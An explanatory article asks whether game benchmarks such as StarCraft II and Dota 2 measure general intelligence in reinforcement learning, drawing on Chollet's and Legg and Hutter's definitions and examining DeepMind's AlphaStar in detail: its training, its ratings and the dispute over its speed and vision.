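# Do game benchmarks such as StarCraft II and Honor of Kings measure progress toward general intelligence in reinforcement learning?

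## What it takes for a game score to measure general intelligence

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a numerical reward based on how well things went, and adjusts itself to earn more reward in future. Since the late 2010s, researchers have tested this method on complex multiplayer video games, chiefly the strategy game StarCraft II and the team games Dota 2 and Honor of Kings. Trained programs have beaten professionals at several of these games. In 2019, DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level in StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions at Dota 2.

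Developers have presented such wins as progress toward broader goals. OpenAI, for example, described Five as "a step towards advanced AI systems" that can handle the complexity of the real world. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) quotes that line and objects that beating top players doesn't measure how well a system copes with anything new. General intelligence is roughly the ability to do well at many different tasks, including unfamiliar ones. A high game score could be evidence of that ability, or only of extensive practice at one game. To tell which, we need to know how the programs learn and what the games involve.

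### Agents, rewards and ratings

The program that plays is the *agent*. At each step it receives an observation (some description of what is on the screen) and picks an action. The game moves on and returns a new observation and a *reward*. The rule by which the agent turns what it has observed into an action is its *policy*, usually a neural network with millions of adjustable numbers, and training consists of changing those numbers. As Li, Ji and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games*, the aim is to maximise the sum of future rewards, with distant ones discounted:

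R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the next reward, r₁ is the one after it, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 0.6% as much as an immediate one. A victory thousands of steps away would count for almost nothing, so long games need a γ very close to 1.

Competitive games also need opponents, and human opponents are slow and expensive. In *self-play*, the agent trains against current or earlier copies of itself, so its opponents improve as it does. TD-Gammon learned backgammon this way in the 1990s. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program of 2016, combined self-play with records of human games, and a year later AlphaGo Zero used self-play without human records. A drawback of self-play is that copies of one agent tend to play alike. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era*, a survey by Luo, Li and colleagues (2026), observes that the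 population of players in training determines which opponents an agent learns to handle.

Chess federations and game companies express a player's strength as a *rating*, a number estimated from wins and losses. In the Elo system, a player rated d points above an opponent should score 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)) on average, or about 76% for a lead of 200 points and 91% for 400. Online games use similar systems, and the rating is often called MMR (matchmaking rating). A rating is relative to a pool of players and to one version of the game. It also averages over opponents' styles of play, so an agent that always loses to one odd strategy can keep a high rating as long as few opponents use it.

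### From chess to StarCraft II and Dota 2

StarCraft II is a real-time strategy game, so players act at the same time instead of taking turns. In the usual one-against-one match, each player starts with a small base, sends workers to gather minerals and gas, spends these on buildings, and uses the buildings to produce an army. A player wins by destroying all of the opponent's buildings. Players see only the parts of the map near their own units. The rest is hidden by a "fog of war", so they have to send scouts to find out what the opponent is preparing. A match can take a few minutes or an hour.

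Dota 2 and Honor of Kings are multiplayer online battle arenas (MOBAs). Two teams of five fight over a map with several lanes that connect their bases. Before the match, each player picks a *hero* with its own abilities from a large roster (more than 100 in Dota 2). Computer-controlled soldiers march down the lanes. Heroes kill these soldiers and enemy heroes to earn gold, which buys equipment, and experience, which strengthens their abilities. A team wins by breaking through the towers that guard the lanes and destroying the main building in the enemy base. The mix of ten heroes strongly affects the match because their abilities combine with and counter one another.

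Earlier tests were simpler than StarCraft II in several ways. In chess and Go, both players see the whole board, and a game ends within a few hundred moves. The Atari console games that DeepMind's programs learned from raw pixels in 2015 have at most 18 combinations of joystick and button inputs, and mostly set one player against a fixed program. *StarCraft II* (Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues, 2017), the paper with which DeepMind and the publisher Blizzard opened the game to researchers, lists the difficulties it adds. Several players compete, and each directs up to hundreds of units. Much of the map is hidden. At any moment, a player chooses among roughly 100 million possible actions. An early decision, such as which units to build, may not show its consequences until the armies meet.

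The last difficulty is working out which decisions led to a win or loss when that result is the only reward. In that paper's experiments, the agent acted once every eight updates of the game. The game runs at up to 22.4 updates a second, so an hour-long match would take about ten thousand decisions. Standard methods could not solve this problem in 2017. They reached novice level on small practice scenarios but made no significant progress on the full game.

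### Why games are attractive tests, and the main objection

There is a good case for using games as benchmarks. Vinyals and colleagues point out that a game has a clear measure of success, supplies plenty of data, and runs identically in every laboratory. People outside the research team designed it to be hard for humans, so researchers cannot tune the problem to suit their algorithm. Many games have a population of experts to play against, and few tests of other abilities come with a ready supply of rated professionals trying their best to win. Because a game is a simulation, researchers can also control it precisely and run thousands of copies at once, whereas a robot would need years and would break things.

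The history of chess suggests that a program can win a game without general intelligence. In 1973 the psychologist and computer scientist Allen Newell wrote that chess involves planning, search, memory and several kinds of learning, and people hoped that a program able to win at it would need all of them. IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 largely by searching enormous numbers of positions. Chollet concludes that researchers had learned how to build a chess program and little else. He argues that people need general intelligence to get good at chess because nobody is born knowing it, but a machine can take a shortcut. Pursuing the shortcut may also take up a whole field's effort. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) recounts how chess drew AI researchers of the 1960s toward deep tree search and away from other problems.

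Chollet argues that developers can raise a system's skill at any fixed task by building in knowledge or supplying more training data, and that neither need make the system better at anything else. His extreme case is a table that stores a good action for every situation met so far and, in a new situation, copies the action from the most similar stored one. With unlimited play, such a table could master any video game. This argument answers defenders of AI without moving the goalposts, which they have long accused critics of doing by declaring each achievement "not thinking" once a computer manages it.

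No real agent could fill such a table for StarCraft II, because the possible situations vastly outnumber those it could meet in any feasible amount of play. A network that wins must therefore apply what it learned in some situations to similar ones. Chollet accounts for this and calls it local generalisation, the ability to handle new cases of a familiar kind. His point that practice can substitute for broader ability still holds, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing how much practice went into it.

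### Two definitions of general intelligence

Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter offered a mathematical definition in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They began by boiling down a collection of psychologists' definitions to an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and then turned each part of the phrase into a symbol:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

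- π is the agent, and Υ(π), "upsilon of pi", is its universal intelligence.
- μ is an environment, meaning anything that takes in actions and sends back observations and rewards. A game is one environment. The sum Σ runs over every environment that a computer program could describe and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
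- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

Giving simpler environments more weight follows Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the facts. An agent in an unknown environment has to guess the rules from limited evidence, and under this weighting, agents that guess simple rules first score higher on average.

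A single game can add no more to Υ than its weight, however well an agent plays it. If the shortest description of a game were 1,000 bits long, far less than any modern video game needs, the game could add at most about 10^(−301). *Universal Intelligence* gives the example of Deep Blue, which scores very high in one fairly complex environment and close to nothing elsewhere. A crude program that records which action has brought reward after each observation would rank above it, because that program would learn simple regularities in a great many environments. Legg and Hutter add that Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

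No one can use Υ as an actual test, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from the definition is not straightforward. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions across a wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor behind the weighting. Υ also doesn't account for practice before the test, which matters a good deal for video games. A network that has already played StarCraft II for centuries is just another agent π, scored only on the reward it collects from the start of the test.

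Chollet puts the cost of practice at the centre. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill over a range of tasks, taking into account what it knew beforehand, how much experience it had, and how far the test departs from the training. His formula, slightly simplified in notation, is

I = average over tasks of [ ω · θ · Σ p(C) · GD / (P + E) ]

The symbol θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value the tester places on solving it. C is a possible course of training, and p(C) is its probability. The sum covers only the courses that bring the system up to θ, so a learner that reaches θ only half the time loses credit. P stands for priors, the share of a solution present in the system at the start. E stands for experience, the relevant new information the system takes in during training.

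Generalisation difficulty (GD) runs from 0 to 1. It compares the shortest program that would have played perfectly throughout training with the shortest program good enough to pass the test. GD is the fraction of the test program that someone would still have to write, given the training program and the system's initial state. If the test only repeats the kind of play seen in training, GD is close to zero, and so is the whole term, whatever the score.

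Under Chollet's definition, a high score in one game means little until we know the other terms. He calls a trained network that plays one game a skill program, and any intelligence belongs to the learning system that produced it.

This definition also has weaknesses. Like Legg and Hutter's, it depends on shortest programs, so in practice people use rough substitutes such as hours played. Chollet admits that fully quantifying prior knowledge would generally be impractical, and he does not present his definition as the only correct one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue on his paper, accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that the whole intuitive notion reduces to it. This doubt is understandable, because a young child learns faster than an adult but can do much less, and someone who needs a job done may reasonably prefer the adult. Still,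 under both definitions, skill at one fixed game is a very small part of general intelligence.

### What a win can and cannot support

In psychology, a test has *construct validity* to the degree that it measures what it is said to measure. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) use intelligence as an example in *Measuring what Matters*. Nobody can observe intelligence directly, so testers need a stand-in, and if the stand-in is poor, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading. With 29 expert reviewers, they examined 445 benchmarks for language models and found that only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence of the benchmark's construct validity. Their sample did not include game benchmarks, but there is no obvious reason to expect that papers on those give such evidence more often.

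Raji and colleagues argue that any benchmark is a finite and rather arbitrary collection, and that adding more tasks will not make it general. They compare such benchmarks to a museum in a Sesame Street children's book, which claims to hold everything in the whole wide world but has a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside. Their examples are ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English language tasks, and they mostly leave game-playing aside. Their argument also applies to games, although a game can produce endless new situations while a data set is fixed. Those situations all come from one set of rules, and Blizzard chose StarCraft II's rules to make an entertaining contest, without guidance from a theory of intelligence.

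Running several tests does not necessarily solve this problem. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a statistical comparison of 56 benchmarks, found cases where scores agreed more closely between tests with similar formats than between tests meant to measure the same ability. An agent that does well on three StarCraft benchmarks may mainly be good at using StarCraft's controls.

*The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes an account on which validity belongs to the interpretation of a score, not to the test itself. On that view, the same win can be excellent evidence for one claim and poor evidence for another, so it would be a mistake to call game scores invalid in general. For game-playing agents, three claims need to be kept separate.

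The most modest claim a game score can support is that a trained agent plays one game well, under the rules and against the kinds of opponents it was tested with. A long enough series of matches against strong players can establish that.

A bolder claim is that the learning method is general, so that the same training procedure would also work for other games or other problems. Luo and colleagues cite DreamerV3, which handled more than 150 tasks with one training configuration while learning a separate policy for each. Such evidence may also be found only later. In 2019 Chollet knew of no application outside board games for AlphaZero, the DeepMind method that had mastered chess, shogi and Go. DeepMind later adapted it to search for faster ways of multiplying matrices.

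The strongest claim is that the agent itself is general, meaning that one trained network can handle games or tasks it was not trained on. A win in a single game is almost no evidence of this. Until it is tested on a game left out of its training, even a network that plays dozens of games has shown only that it can store many skills. Luo and colleagues call strong performance within one game and transfer to another "separate achievements".

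### Three checks

Three checks help to decide how far up that ladder a result reaches.

*Sample efficiency* is how little practice an agent needs to reach a given level of skill. It stands in for the E in Chollet's formula and mostly reflects the learning method. Researchers usually count practice in game time, so an agent can accumulate years of it in days because many copies run in parallel and faster than real time. The count is fair only if it comes with an account of built-in knowledge, since an agent that starts from a large library of human matches benefits from other people's practice, and one with hand-written opening strategies benefits from its programmers' knowledge. Comparisons also need a fixed level of skill, because reaching amateur level quickly is a different achievement from reaching professional level slowly.

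The second check is *generalisation to held-out conditions*, meaning levels, characters or games kept out of training. It corresponds to GD, and its strength as evidence depends on what the testers held out. A new map keeps the controls and rules, a new game mode may change the goal, and a new game changes more, although success there may still rest on skills the games share, such as steering and aiming. Chollet insists that the developers must not know the held-out conditions either, since otherwise they can prepare the agent for them. For Dota 2, he suggests measuring how quickly a trained agent learns heroes it has never played, which a strong human does on the first try, or how quickly it learns a rival game such as League of Legends.

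*Robustness to unusual opponents* deserves a separate check because in a competitive game the opponent is part of the environment, so an unusual strategy changes the problem even when the rules stay the same. Self-play may never produce such a strategy, and ratings can hide an agent's weakness against it. A predictably weak opponent can also make an agent look better than it is. Vinyals and colleagues warn that StarCraft II's built-in opponent, for example, follows narrow scripted strategies and is easy to exploit. Robustness matters even for the modest claim that an agent plays the game well. Chollet's main example is OpenAI Five, which he says ordinary players learned to beat reliably within days of its public release.

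In a hypothetical example that combines these checks, two agents play the same strategy game and each wins 90% of its matches against the same group of experts. Both therefore rank equally on the leaderboard, about 380 Elo points above the group. Agent A has had 50 hours of practice, while Agent B has had 10,000 years, about 1.75 million times as much. The testers then change what several units cost and add a new unit, without telling either development team beforehand. Each agent plays 100 matches against the experts, who have also had no time to prepare, and then gets 50 hours of practice on the new version.

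| | Practice | Original game | Altered game, first 100 matches | Altered game, after 50 more hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50 hours | 90% | 70% | 88% |
| Agent B | 10,000 years | 90% | 35% | 41% |

With 100 matches each, the margin of error is about ±9 percentage points, so the 35-point gap in the first matches is not luck. Agent B was skilled at the original game, but much of what it had learned was tied to the old prices and units, and its learning method is too slow for it to recover in 50 hours. Agent A's learning method looks far better, and its policy also held up better before any new practice.

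Suppose instead that B had won 85% of its first matches on the altered game and A only 30%. B's practice would then have produced skill that extends beyond one version of the game, and B would be the better finished product, although its learning method would still need an enormous amount of practice. Neither set of results would show that A or B could play a different game.

A would look less impressive if its programmers had written the opening strategies by hand and left only the fighting to be learned. The figure of 50 hours would then be misleading, because A would have had most of the relevant knowledge before practice began. If an amateur also found that sending every worker to attack in the first minute beats A nine times out of ten, the 90% win rate against experts would need to be qualified as applying only to opponents who play sensibly.

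## AlphaStar in StarCraft II

DeepMind's AlphaStar reached grandmaster level, the top league of human StarCraft II players, in 2019. It is a good first case because its developers documented it unusually well. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the training in detail and reports how much weaker the agent became when parts of the training were left out. AlphaStar began with a large amount of knowledge from human players and had more than a thousand years of practice, and its rating is hard to interpret without taking both into account.

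Each StarCraft II player picks one of three races, Terran, Protoss or Zerg, which have different units and buildings and need different strategies. DeepMind trained a separate neural network for each race. At every step the network receives a coarse map and a list of visible units, with details such as position and health. It chooses an action (move, attack, build and so on), which units should do it, where, and how long to wait before the next observation. One order can go to any subset of the agent's units, so these choices combine into about 10^26 possible actions.

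### Imitating human players

Training began with 971,000 recorded games by players in roughly the top 22% of the rankings. At each moment of a game, the network received what the player could observe and predicted the player's next action. DeepMind then adjusted the network to bring its prediction closer to what the player had done. This stage involved no reward and no trial and error. A second round used only 16,000 games, all won by players rated above 6,200. It raised the network's win rate against "Elite", a strong built-in opponent, from 87% to 96% in Protoss-against-Protoss matches.

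Vinyals and colleagues also summarized each recorded game in a form they call z. It lists the first 20 units and buildings the player made, and the kinds of units, buildings and upgrades that appeared during the game. The network received z as an extra input, so it learned to play in a requested style. For example, given the z of a game that opened with early aircraft, it attempts the same opening. The researchers left z blank in 10% of cases, so the network also learned to play without a requested style.

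The three networks trained only by imitation averaged a rating of 3,699 on Battle.net, Blizzard's online service, above 84% of ranked human players.

### Reinforcement learning with a tie to human play

In the next stage the networks played against each other and learned from the results. A win earned a reward of +1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. DeepMind used no discount (γ = 1), so a win after an hour was worth as much as a win after five minutes.

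Part of the network, called the value function, predicts the final result from the current situation. When play turns out better than predicted, training makes the actions that led there more likely. When it turns out worse, training makes them less likely. The difficulty is that a game contains thousands of actions and only one result. An agent may launch a brilliant attack in the fifth minute and blunder in the tenth, and the loss then counts against both. DeepMind reduced this problem with a rule it calls the upgoing policy update, which credits the action at step t with a return G:

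G(t) = r(t) + G(t+1), if the next action is at least as good as the policy's average

G(t) = r(t) + V(t+1), otherwise

Here r(t) is the immediate reward and V(t+1) is the value function's prediction for the next situation. As long as the agent keeps playing well, the rule bases credit on what happened in the game. At the first below-average action, it uses the prediction instead, so the blunder in the tenth minute no longer counts against the attack in the fifth. In a test against fixed opponents, this rule raised the average win rate from 73% to 82%. During training only, the value function also received information about the opponent's hidden units. Without that information, the win rate was 22%.

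Human games continued to influence the agents. Training penalized an agent whenever its action probabilities moved away from those of the imitation network. In some of their games, the main agents also drew a random z from the human data and received extra reward for following it. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight well with ground units. If it tries building aircraft, it will handle them badly at first and lose more often, so trial and error will push it back to ground units. Finding a good air strategy by chance would take a precise sequence of thousands of steps. The penalty and the extra reward keep such strategies in the agent's repertoire until it can play them well.

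DeepMind measured how much human data mattered by training agents with different amounts of it and rating them on an internal Elo scale, on which a program that never acts scores zero.

| Agent | Elo |
|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without human data | 149 |
| Built-in opponent, "very easy" | 418 |
| Built-in opponent, "Elite" | 603 |
| Imitation only | 936 |
| Reinforcement learning, starting from the imitation network | 1,020 |
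| The same, with the penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with the penalty and z | 1,540 |

The agent trained without human data scored well below the weakest built-in opponent in the table. Even when it started from the imitation network, reinforcement learning added only 84 points until DeepMind introduced the penalty, which added another 380. AlphaStar therefore relied on human games, unlike AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without them. In Chollet's terms, a large part of AlphaStar's skill came from priors.

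These experiments were small, however. They used one map and one pairing of races, and each agent trained for 10^10 steps, about a twentieth of the final agents' total as estimated from the full system's speed. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the October announcement of the results, says that an agent without prior knowledge would have almost no chance of finding successful strategies. The table is consistent with that claim but doesn't rule out success with more training or a better method of exploration.

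### The league

Agents that only play copies of themselves can go in circles. If strategy A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors, an agent may learn each of them in turn, forget how to beat the others and never improve. One remedy, *fictitious self-play*, is to train against an even mixture of all past versions. Many of those versions soon become too weak to teach the agent anything, so DeepMind weighted the mixture toward opponents that still cause trouble. If agent A beats opponent B with probability x, the chance that A's next game is against B is

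f(x) / (sum of f over all candidate opponents), with f(x) = (1 − x)^p

The exponent p controls how strongly the weighting favors the hardest opponents. The table below gives an example with three opponents and p = 2. It also shows x(1 − x), an alternative weighting that DeepMind used for struggling agents.

| A's win rate against the opponent | (1 − x)² | Chance of selection | x(1 − x) | Chance of selection |
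|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01 | 1% | 0.09 | 18% |
| 50% | 0.25 | 28% | 0.25 | 50% |
| 20% | 0.64 | 71% | 0.16 | 32% |

An even mixture would give each opponent a third of the games. With the squared weighting, A plays mostly against the opponent that beats it four times out of five, and never against an opponent it always beats. A therefore gets frequent practice against a strategy it can't handle, even if that strategy is rare and A easily beats most other opponents. The alternative weighting favours even matches, because a weak agent can learn more from them than from repeated losses.

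Better matchmaking doesn't help if nobody in the pool plays the strategy that would expose a weakness. DeepMind therefore trained 12 agents together in what it calls a league, and nine of them had the job of finding weaknesses:

- Three *main agents*, one for each race, were the ones that would later face people. They spent 35% of their games on self-play and 50% on past members of the league, selected by the squared-style weighting. The rest went to old rivals they could no longer beat and to past main exploiters.
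- Three *main exploiters* played only against the main agents and their earlier copies. When one of them could beat all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or had used up its allotted time, the system stored a copy of it and reset it to the imitation network.
- Six *league exploiters* trained against the whole league and looked for strategies that none of its members could handle. The system sometimes reset these too.

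Stored copies stayed in the league as fixed opponents, and by the end there were almost 900. An exploiter can be a useful training partner without being a good all-round player, for instance by knowing one nasty opening. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *We spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, Oriol Vinyals gave the example of AlphaStar learning to build careful walls at the entrance to its base. He credited this especially to exploiters, which would slip through any gap.

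The league helped, at least on DeepMind's internal scale. Main agents alone reached a rating of 1,540, adding main exploiters raised this to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. Another comparison shows the limits of what a rating measures. Plain self-play and a half-and-half mixture of self-play and the weighted selection had almost identical ratings, at 1,519 and 1,540. But Vinyals and colleagues also measured each agent's worst result against its own past versions, which averaged a 46% win rate for plain self-play and 71% for the mixture. The ratings barely reflected that the plain self-play agent had forgotten how to beat opponents it once could.

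DeepMind also tested the main agents against 17 strategies it had kept out of the league, including early aircraft and a rush with defensive cannons. The main agents did better against them as training continued. This is a held-out test of robustness, but a fairly gentle one, because DeepMind picked the strategies itself and trained the opponents with its own methods. A human trying to break the agent could study its play and invent a strategy to beat it.

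### Ratings on Battle.net

For the main evaluation, AlphaStar played ordinary ranked games on the European Battle.net server in 2019. Most human players chose to take part in the experiment. AlphaStar used anonymous accounts, so players didn't know which of their opponents it was. Battle.net's usual system matched it with opponents of similar strength. The final agents played 30 games with each race.

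| Race | Wins | Rating | Ranked players below this rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 | 99.76% |

Under Blizzard's rating model, 18 wins in 30 games are only enough to estimate a rating to within roughly 250 points either way. But the Zerg agent would still be above about 99.5% of ranked players if its rating were 250 points lower, so there is little doubt that AlphaStar played the game very well.

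AlphaStar wasn't superhuman, though later accounts sometimes describe it that way. Of the roughly 90,000 ranked players on the European server, about 60 rated above the Protoss agent, 130 above the Terran agent and 220 above the Zerg agent. Dario "TLO" Wünsch, a professional player who advised DeepMind and co-wrote the AlphaStar paper, was rated 6,336 at the time, slightly higher than the Protoss agent.

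### Over a thousand years of practice

The 12 agents trained for 44 days on 384 of Google's tensor processing units (chips designed for neural networks), 32 per agent. Each agent also used ordinary processors to run 16,000 simultaneous matches. A trained agent needs only one high-end consumer graphics card to play.

Vinyals and colleagues report the speed of this system without converting it into years of play, but the conversion is simple. Each agent's training computers processed about 50,000 steps a second, and the average step covered about 0.37 seconds of game time. There are 3.8 million seconds in 44 days, so

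50,000 × 0.37 × 3.8 million ≈ 70 billion seconds ≈ 2,200 years

The system trained on each stretch of play twice. If the 50,000 steps include these repeats, the total falls to about 1,100 years. Running 16,000 matches at normal speed for 44 days would amount to about 1,900 years, so the estimate is probably about right. At ten minutes a game, each agent practiced for the equivalent of 60 to 120 million games.

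A human professional who practised ten hours every day for ten years would accumulate a little over four years of continuous play, and many professionals have surely done less. By this count, a single AlphaStar agent needed some 250 to 500 times as much practice to reach a similar level. The main agents also trained with other members of the league, which existed to make them stronger, and all 12 agents together had between 13,000 and 27,000 years of play.

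The human recordings add little to this total. At ten minutes each, 971,000 games come to about 18 years, less than 2% of one agent's practice. Yet in the small-scale experiments, agents trained without the recordings couldn't beat an opponent meant for beginners. Some hours of play contain much more useful information than others, so hours are a poor measure of experience. This is one reason Chollet's E measures relevant information rather than time.

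This comparison is a little unfair to AlphaStar, because people also bring knowledge from outside the game. A new player already understands what a wall is for and can read the description of a unit, while AlphaStar had to learn everything from StarCraft itself. But the ability to apply such knowledge to a new game is largely what the question of general intelligence is about.

### What the ladder games did not test

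A few weeks before the evaluation, Blizzard replaced some of the seven maps in the official pool. DeepMind didn't retrain AlphaStar and had it play only on the four maps that remained from the old pool. The rules allowed this, since human players may also limit themselves to four maps, but DeepMind missed an opportunity to test whether AlphaStar's skill carried over to the three unfamiliar maps. A human grandmaster would presumably play somewhat worse on new maps but still at grandmaster level.

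AlphaStar's networks shared a design and a training procedure, but each learned to play only one race. A human who specialises in Protoss can usually play Terran reasonably well, because scouting, timing and managing an economy matter for every race. Nobody tested whether the Protoss network would learn Terran faster than an untrained one. Faster learning would have been direct evidence of transfer.

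The third omission is robustness. Vinyals and colleagues state that their conditions don't directly measure how far opponents could exploit AlphaStar through repeated play. Anonymity makes the rating fair, since opponents treat the agent like any other player, but it also prevents them from studying it. DeepMind stopped an earlier round of games, with the midpoint version of AlphaStar, because the agent was no longer anonymous after 50 games. OpenAI, by contrast, let the public try to beat its Dota 2 agent.

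Some evidence suggests that determined opponents would have found weaknesses to exploit in AlphaStar. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, looked at games that players had posted because they suspected their opponent was AlphaStar. The suspected agent sometimes trapped its own units behind its buildings, crowded its army into a dangerous bottleneck to chase a single enemy, or stuck with a plan that was clearly failing. Skilled humans almost never do these things. The games came from before the final results, and players may have posted the strangest ones, so we can't use them to estimate how often such mistakes occurred. But they suggest that AlphaStar reached its rating with a different mix of strengths and weaknesses from a human grandmaster. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, another professional, said in October that he could still spot some of its weaknesses.

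DeepMind presented AlphaStar as evidence for general learning methods, though the paper is more careful about this than much of the publicity. The paper assesses each component separately. The reinforcement learning algorithm should work in any environment with rewards, and the league in any multiplayer game. Imitation works only where there are plenty of human demonstrations, and choosing what to put in z took knowledge of StarCraft. These claims about where the method could work are reasonable, but the paper contains no experiment in a second game.

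### The dispute over speed and vision

DeepMind had presented an earlier version of AlphaStar nine months before the grandmaster result, and the reaction was much less friendly. In December 2018, this version played five private games against TLO and five against MaNa, and won all ten. TLO normally plays Zerg but had to play Protoss. MaNa is a Protoss specialist who apparently placed 13th in that year's championship circuit, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*. DeepMind revealed the results on 24 January 2019 and broadcast a live game in which MaNa beat a modified version.

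All the games were Protoss against Protoss on a single map. The professionals also faced a different agent in every game, so they couldn't use what they had learned about one opponent against the next. But most of the argument was about how AlphaStar interacted with the game.

StarCraft players measure speed in actions per minute (APM). In its January 2019 announcement, *AlphaStar*, DeepMind reported an average of 277 for AlphaStar, 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions rather than faster clicking. Aleksi Pietikäinen replied that the averages were misleading. According to a summary on the forum LessWrong, *Did AlphaStar just click faster*, he found five-second stretches above 1,000 APM, while the fastest human can't keep up more than 500 for longer than a second or two. Boing Boing reported his argument that AlphaStar had played with superhuman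 speed and precision, probably because it imitated humans. People click far more often than they need to. An agent that copies this habit needs a generous speed limit to play at all, and can then use that limit for useful actions in a fight.

Korzekwa checked the dispute against recordings of the games and of 15 other matches between professionals. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar averaged 180 APM to MaNa's 270, and its five-second peak was also lower (495 to 615). But MaNa peaked early in the game, while switching back and forth between his workers and his main building without giving them orders, whereas AlphaStar peaked in battle, where nearly every action mattered. Human professionals mostly peaked at 200 to 350 APM in combat, and Korzekwa found no clear case above about 450. In its games against MaNa, AlphaStar exceeded 400 APM for five seconds 14 times, and 500 APM six times.

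Korzekwa had to judge by eye which moments counted as combat, and the peak speeds he found are much lower than Pietikäinen's. But both analyses support the same conclusion, and DeepMind later added a note to its announcement that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than those of both professionals. Korzekwa seems right to conclude that speed substantially influenced the matches.

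A StarCraft player who commented on *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* argued instead that human hands are fast enough to control units individually, and that people are limited by the time they need to work out what to do. On this view, AlphaStar was fast because it thought quickly, much as a chess computer wins at speed chess by finding good moves quickly rather than by moving the pieces quickly. This may well be true of many fights, but quick tactical calculation is a much narrower ability than long-term planning under uncertainty, which was the main reason for choosing StarCraft II as a test.

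The December version of AlphaStar also received information about every visible unit on the map at once, while a human player sees one part of the map at a time and has to move the camera to see the rest. For the live game in January, DeepMind trained a version that had to move a camera, and MaNa beat it by harassing its base in a way it couldn't counter. DeepMind had estimated this version's rating at over 7,000 on an internal scale, well above MaNa's, which shows that a rating earned mostly against other agents can be a poor guide to performance against people.

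It is unclear from this loss how much the camera mattered. Korzekwa points out that this version had trained for only seven days, half as long as the agents that beat MaNa in December. Agents with that much training lost 94% of their games against the fully trained ones. He also considers the possibility that all the agents had flaws of this kind and MaNa needed six games to find one.

For the version that reached grandmaster level, DeepMind consulted professionals and changed the interface:

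- *Speed:* AlphaStar could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds. Moving the camera counted as an action. Selecting units, choosing an ability and picking a target together counted as one, although the game's own counter may record three.
- *Vision:* AlphaStar had to move a camera, and most details of enemy units outside its view stayed hidden.
- *Delay:* About 110 milliseconds passed between an observation and the resulting action. The agent also decided in advance when to look again, on average after 370 milliseconds, so a surprise in between could catch it out.

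On Battle.net, AlphaStar's average rate of effective actions, a count meant to exclude useless clicks, was slightly above that of its human opponents (187 a minute against 165 for Protoss). Its peaks were clearly lower, since in the fastest 0.1% of moments the Protoss agent exceeded 503 effective actions a minute and the humans exceeded 739. TLO found the new conditions very fair, although as a member of the team he wasn't a neutral judge. AlphaStar still received exact numbers where people have to read a screen, never misclicked, and could select any group of units in a single action.

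DeepMind also trained agents under different speed limits, and the agent trained under the normal limit had the highest rating, 1,540 Elo. Halving the limit made almost no difference (1,536), but cutting it to a tenth reduced the rating to 1,145. The rating also fell when the limit was doubled (1,411) or removed (1,392). Vinyals and colleagues suggest that a faster agent may focus on perfecting small fights and learn fewer strategies.

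These experiments don't rule out that speed helped in December 2018. They measured how agents performed against other agents after a fairly short training run, whereas the December agents played people, who can't match such bursts however well they plan. A speed limit can help agents learn even if playing without one can give them an advantage over humans.

If AlphaStar won its battles through control that no human could match, its ten victories are mainly evidence of control. The later limits make the grandmaster rating better evidence of strategy. But Korzekwa cautions that either AI systems can plan far ahead, weigh competing priorities and develop working tactics, or some tasks that seem to require these abilities can be done without much of them.

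Canaan, Salge and colleagues (2019), in *Leveling the Playing Field*, distinguish several kinds of fairness in matches between people and machines. AlphaStar's speed and camera view fall under what they call output and input fairness, and DeepMind largely corrected both. *Experience fairness* asks whether both sides have had the same amount of practice, and *knowledge fairness* whether both could draw on the same information compiled by others. AlphaStar had an enormous advantage in practice, and no one proposed a rule against it. Canaan and colleagues observe that when humans play each other, we treat such differences as part of a player's skill. That makes sense in a tournament, which aims to find the better player, but a measure of general intelligence that does the same ignores the most important difference between AlphaStar and its opponents.

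"Leveling the Playing Field: Fairness in AI Versus Human Game Benchmarks" concludes that a completely fair match would require an artificial opponent practically identical to a human, and that success in any single game can't establish human-level intelligence.

### Later agents

Since 2019, researchers have tried to get similar results with fewer resources. *AlphaStar Unplugged* by Mathieu and colleagues (2023) turned StarCraft II into a test of *offline* reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed collection of recorded games and doesn't play new ones during training. This makes it much easier to account for practice, because every agent gets the same recordings and can't make up for a poor method with more self-play. However, the agent still depends on other people having played the game first.

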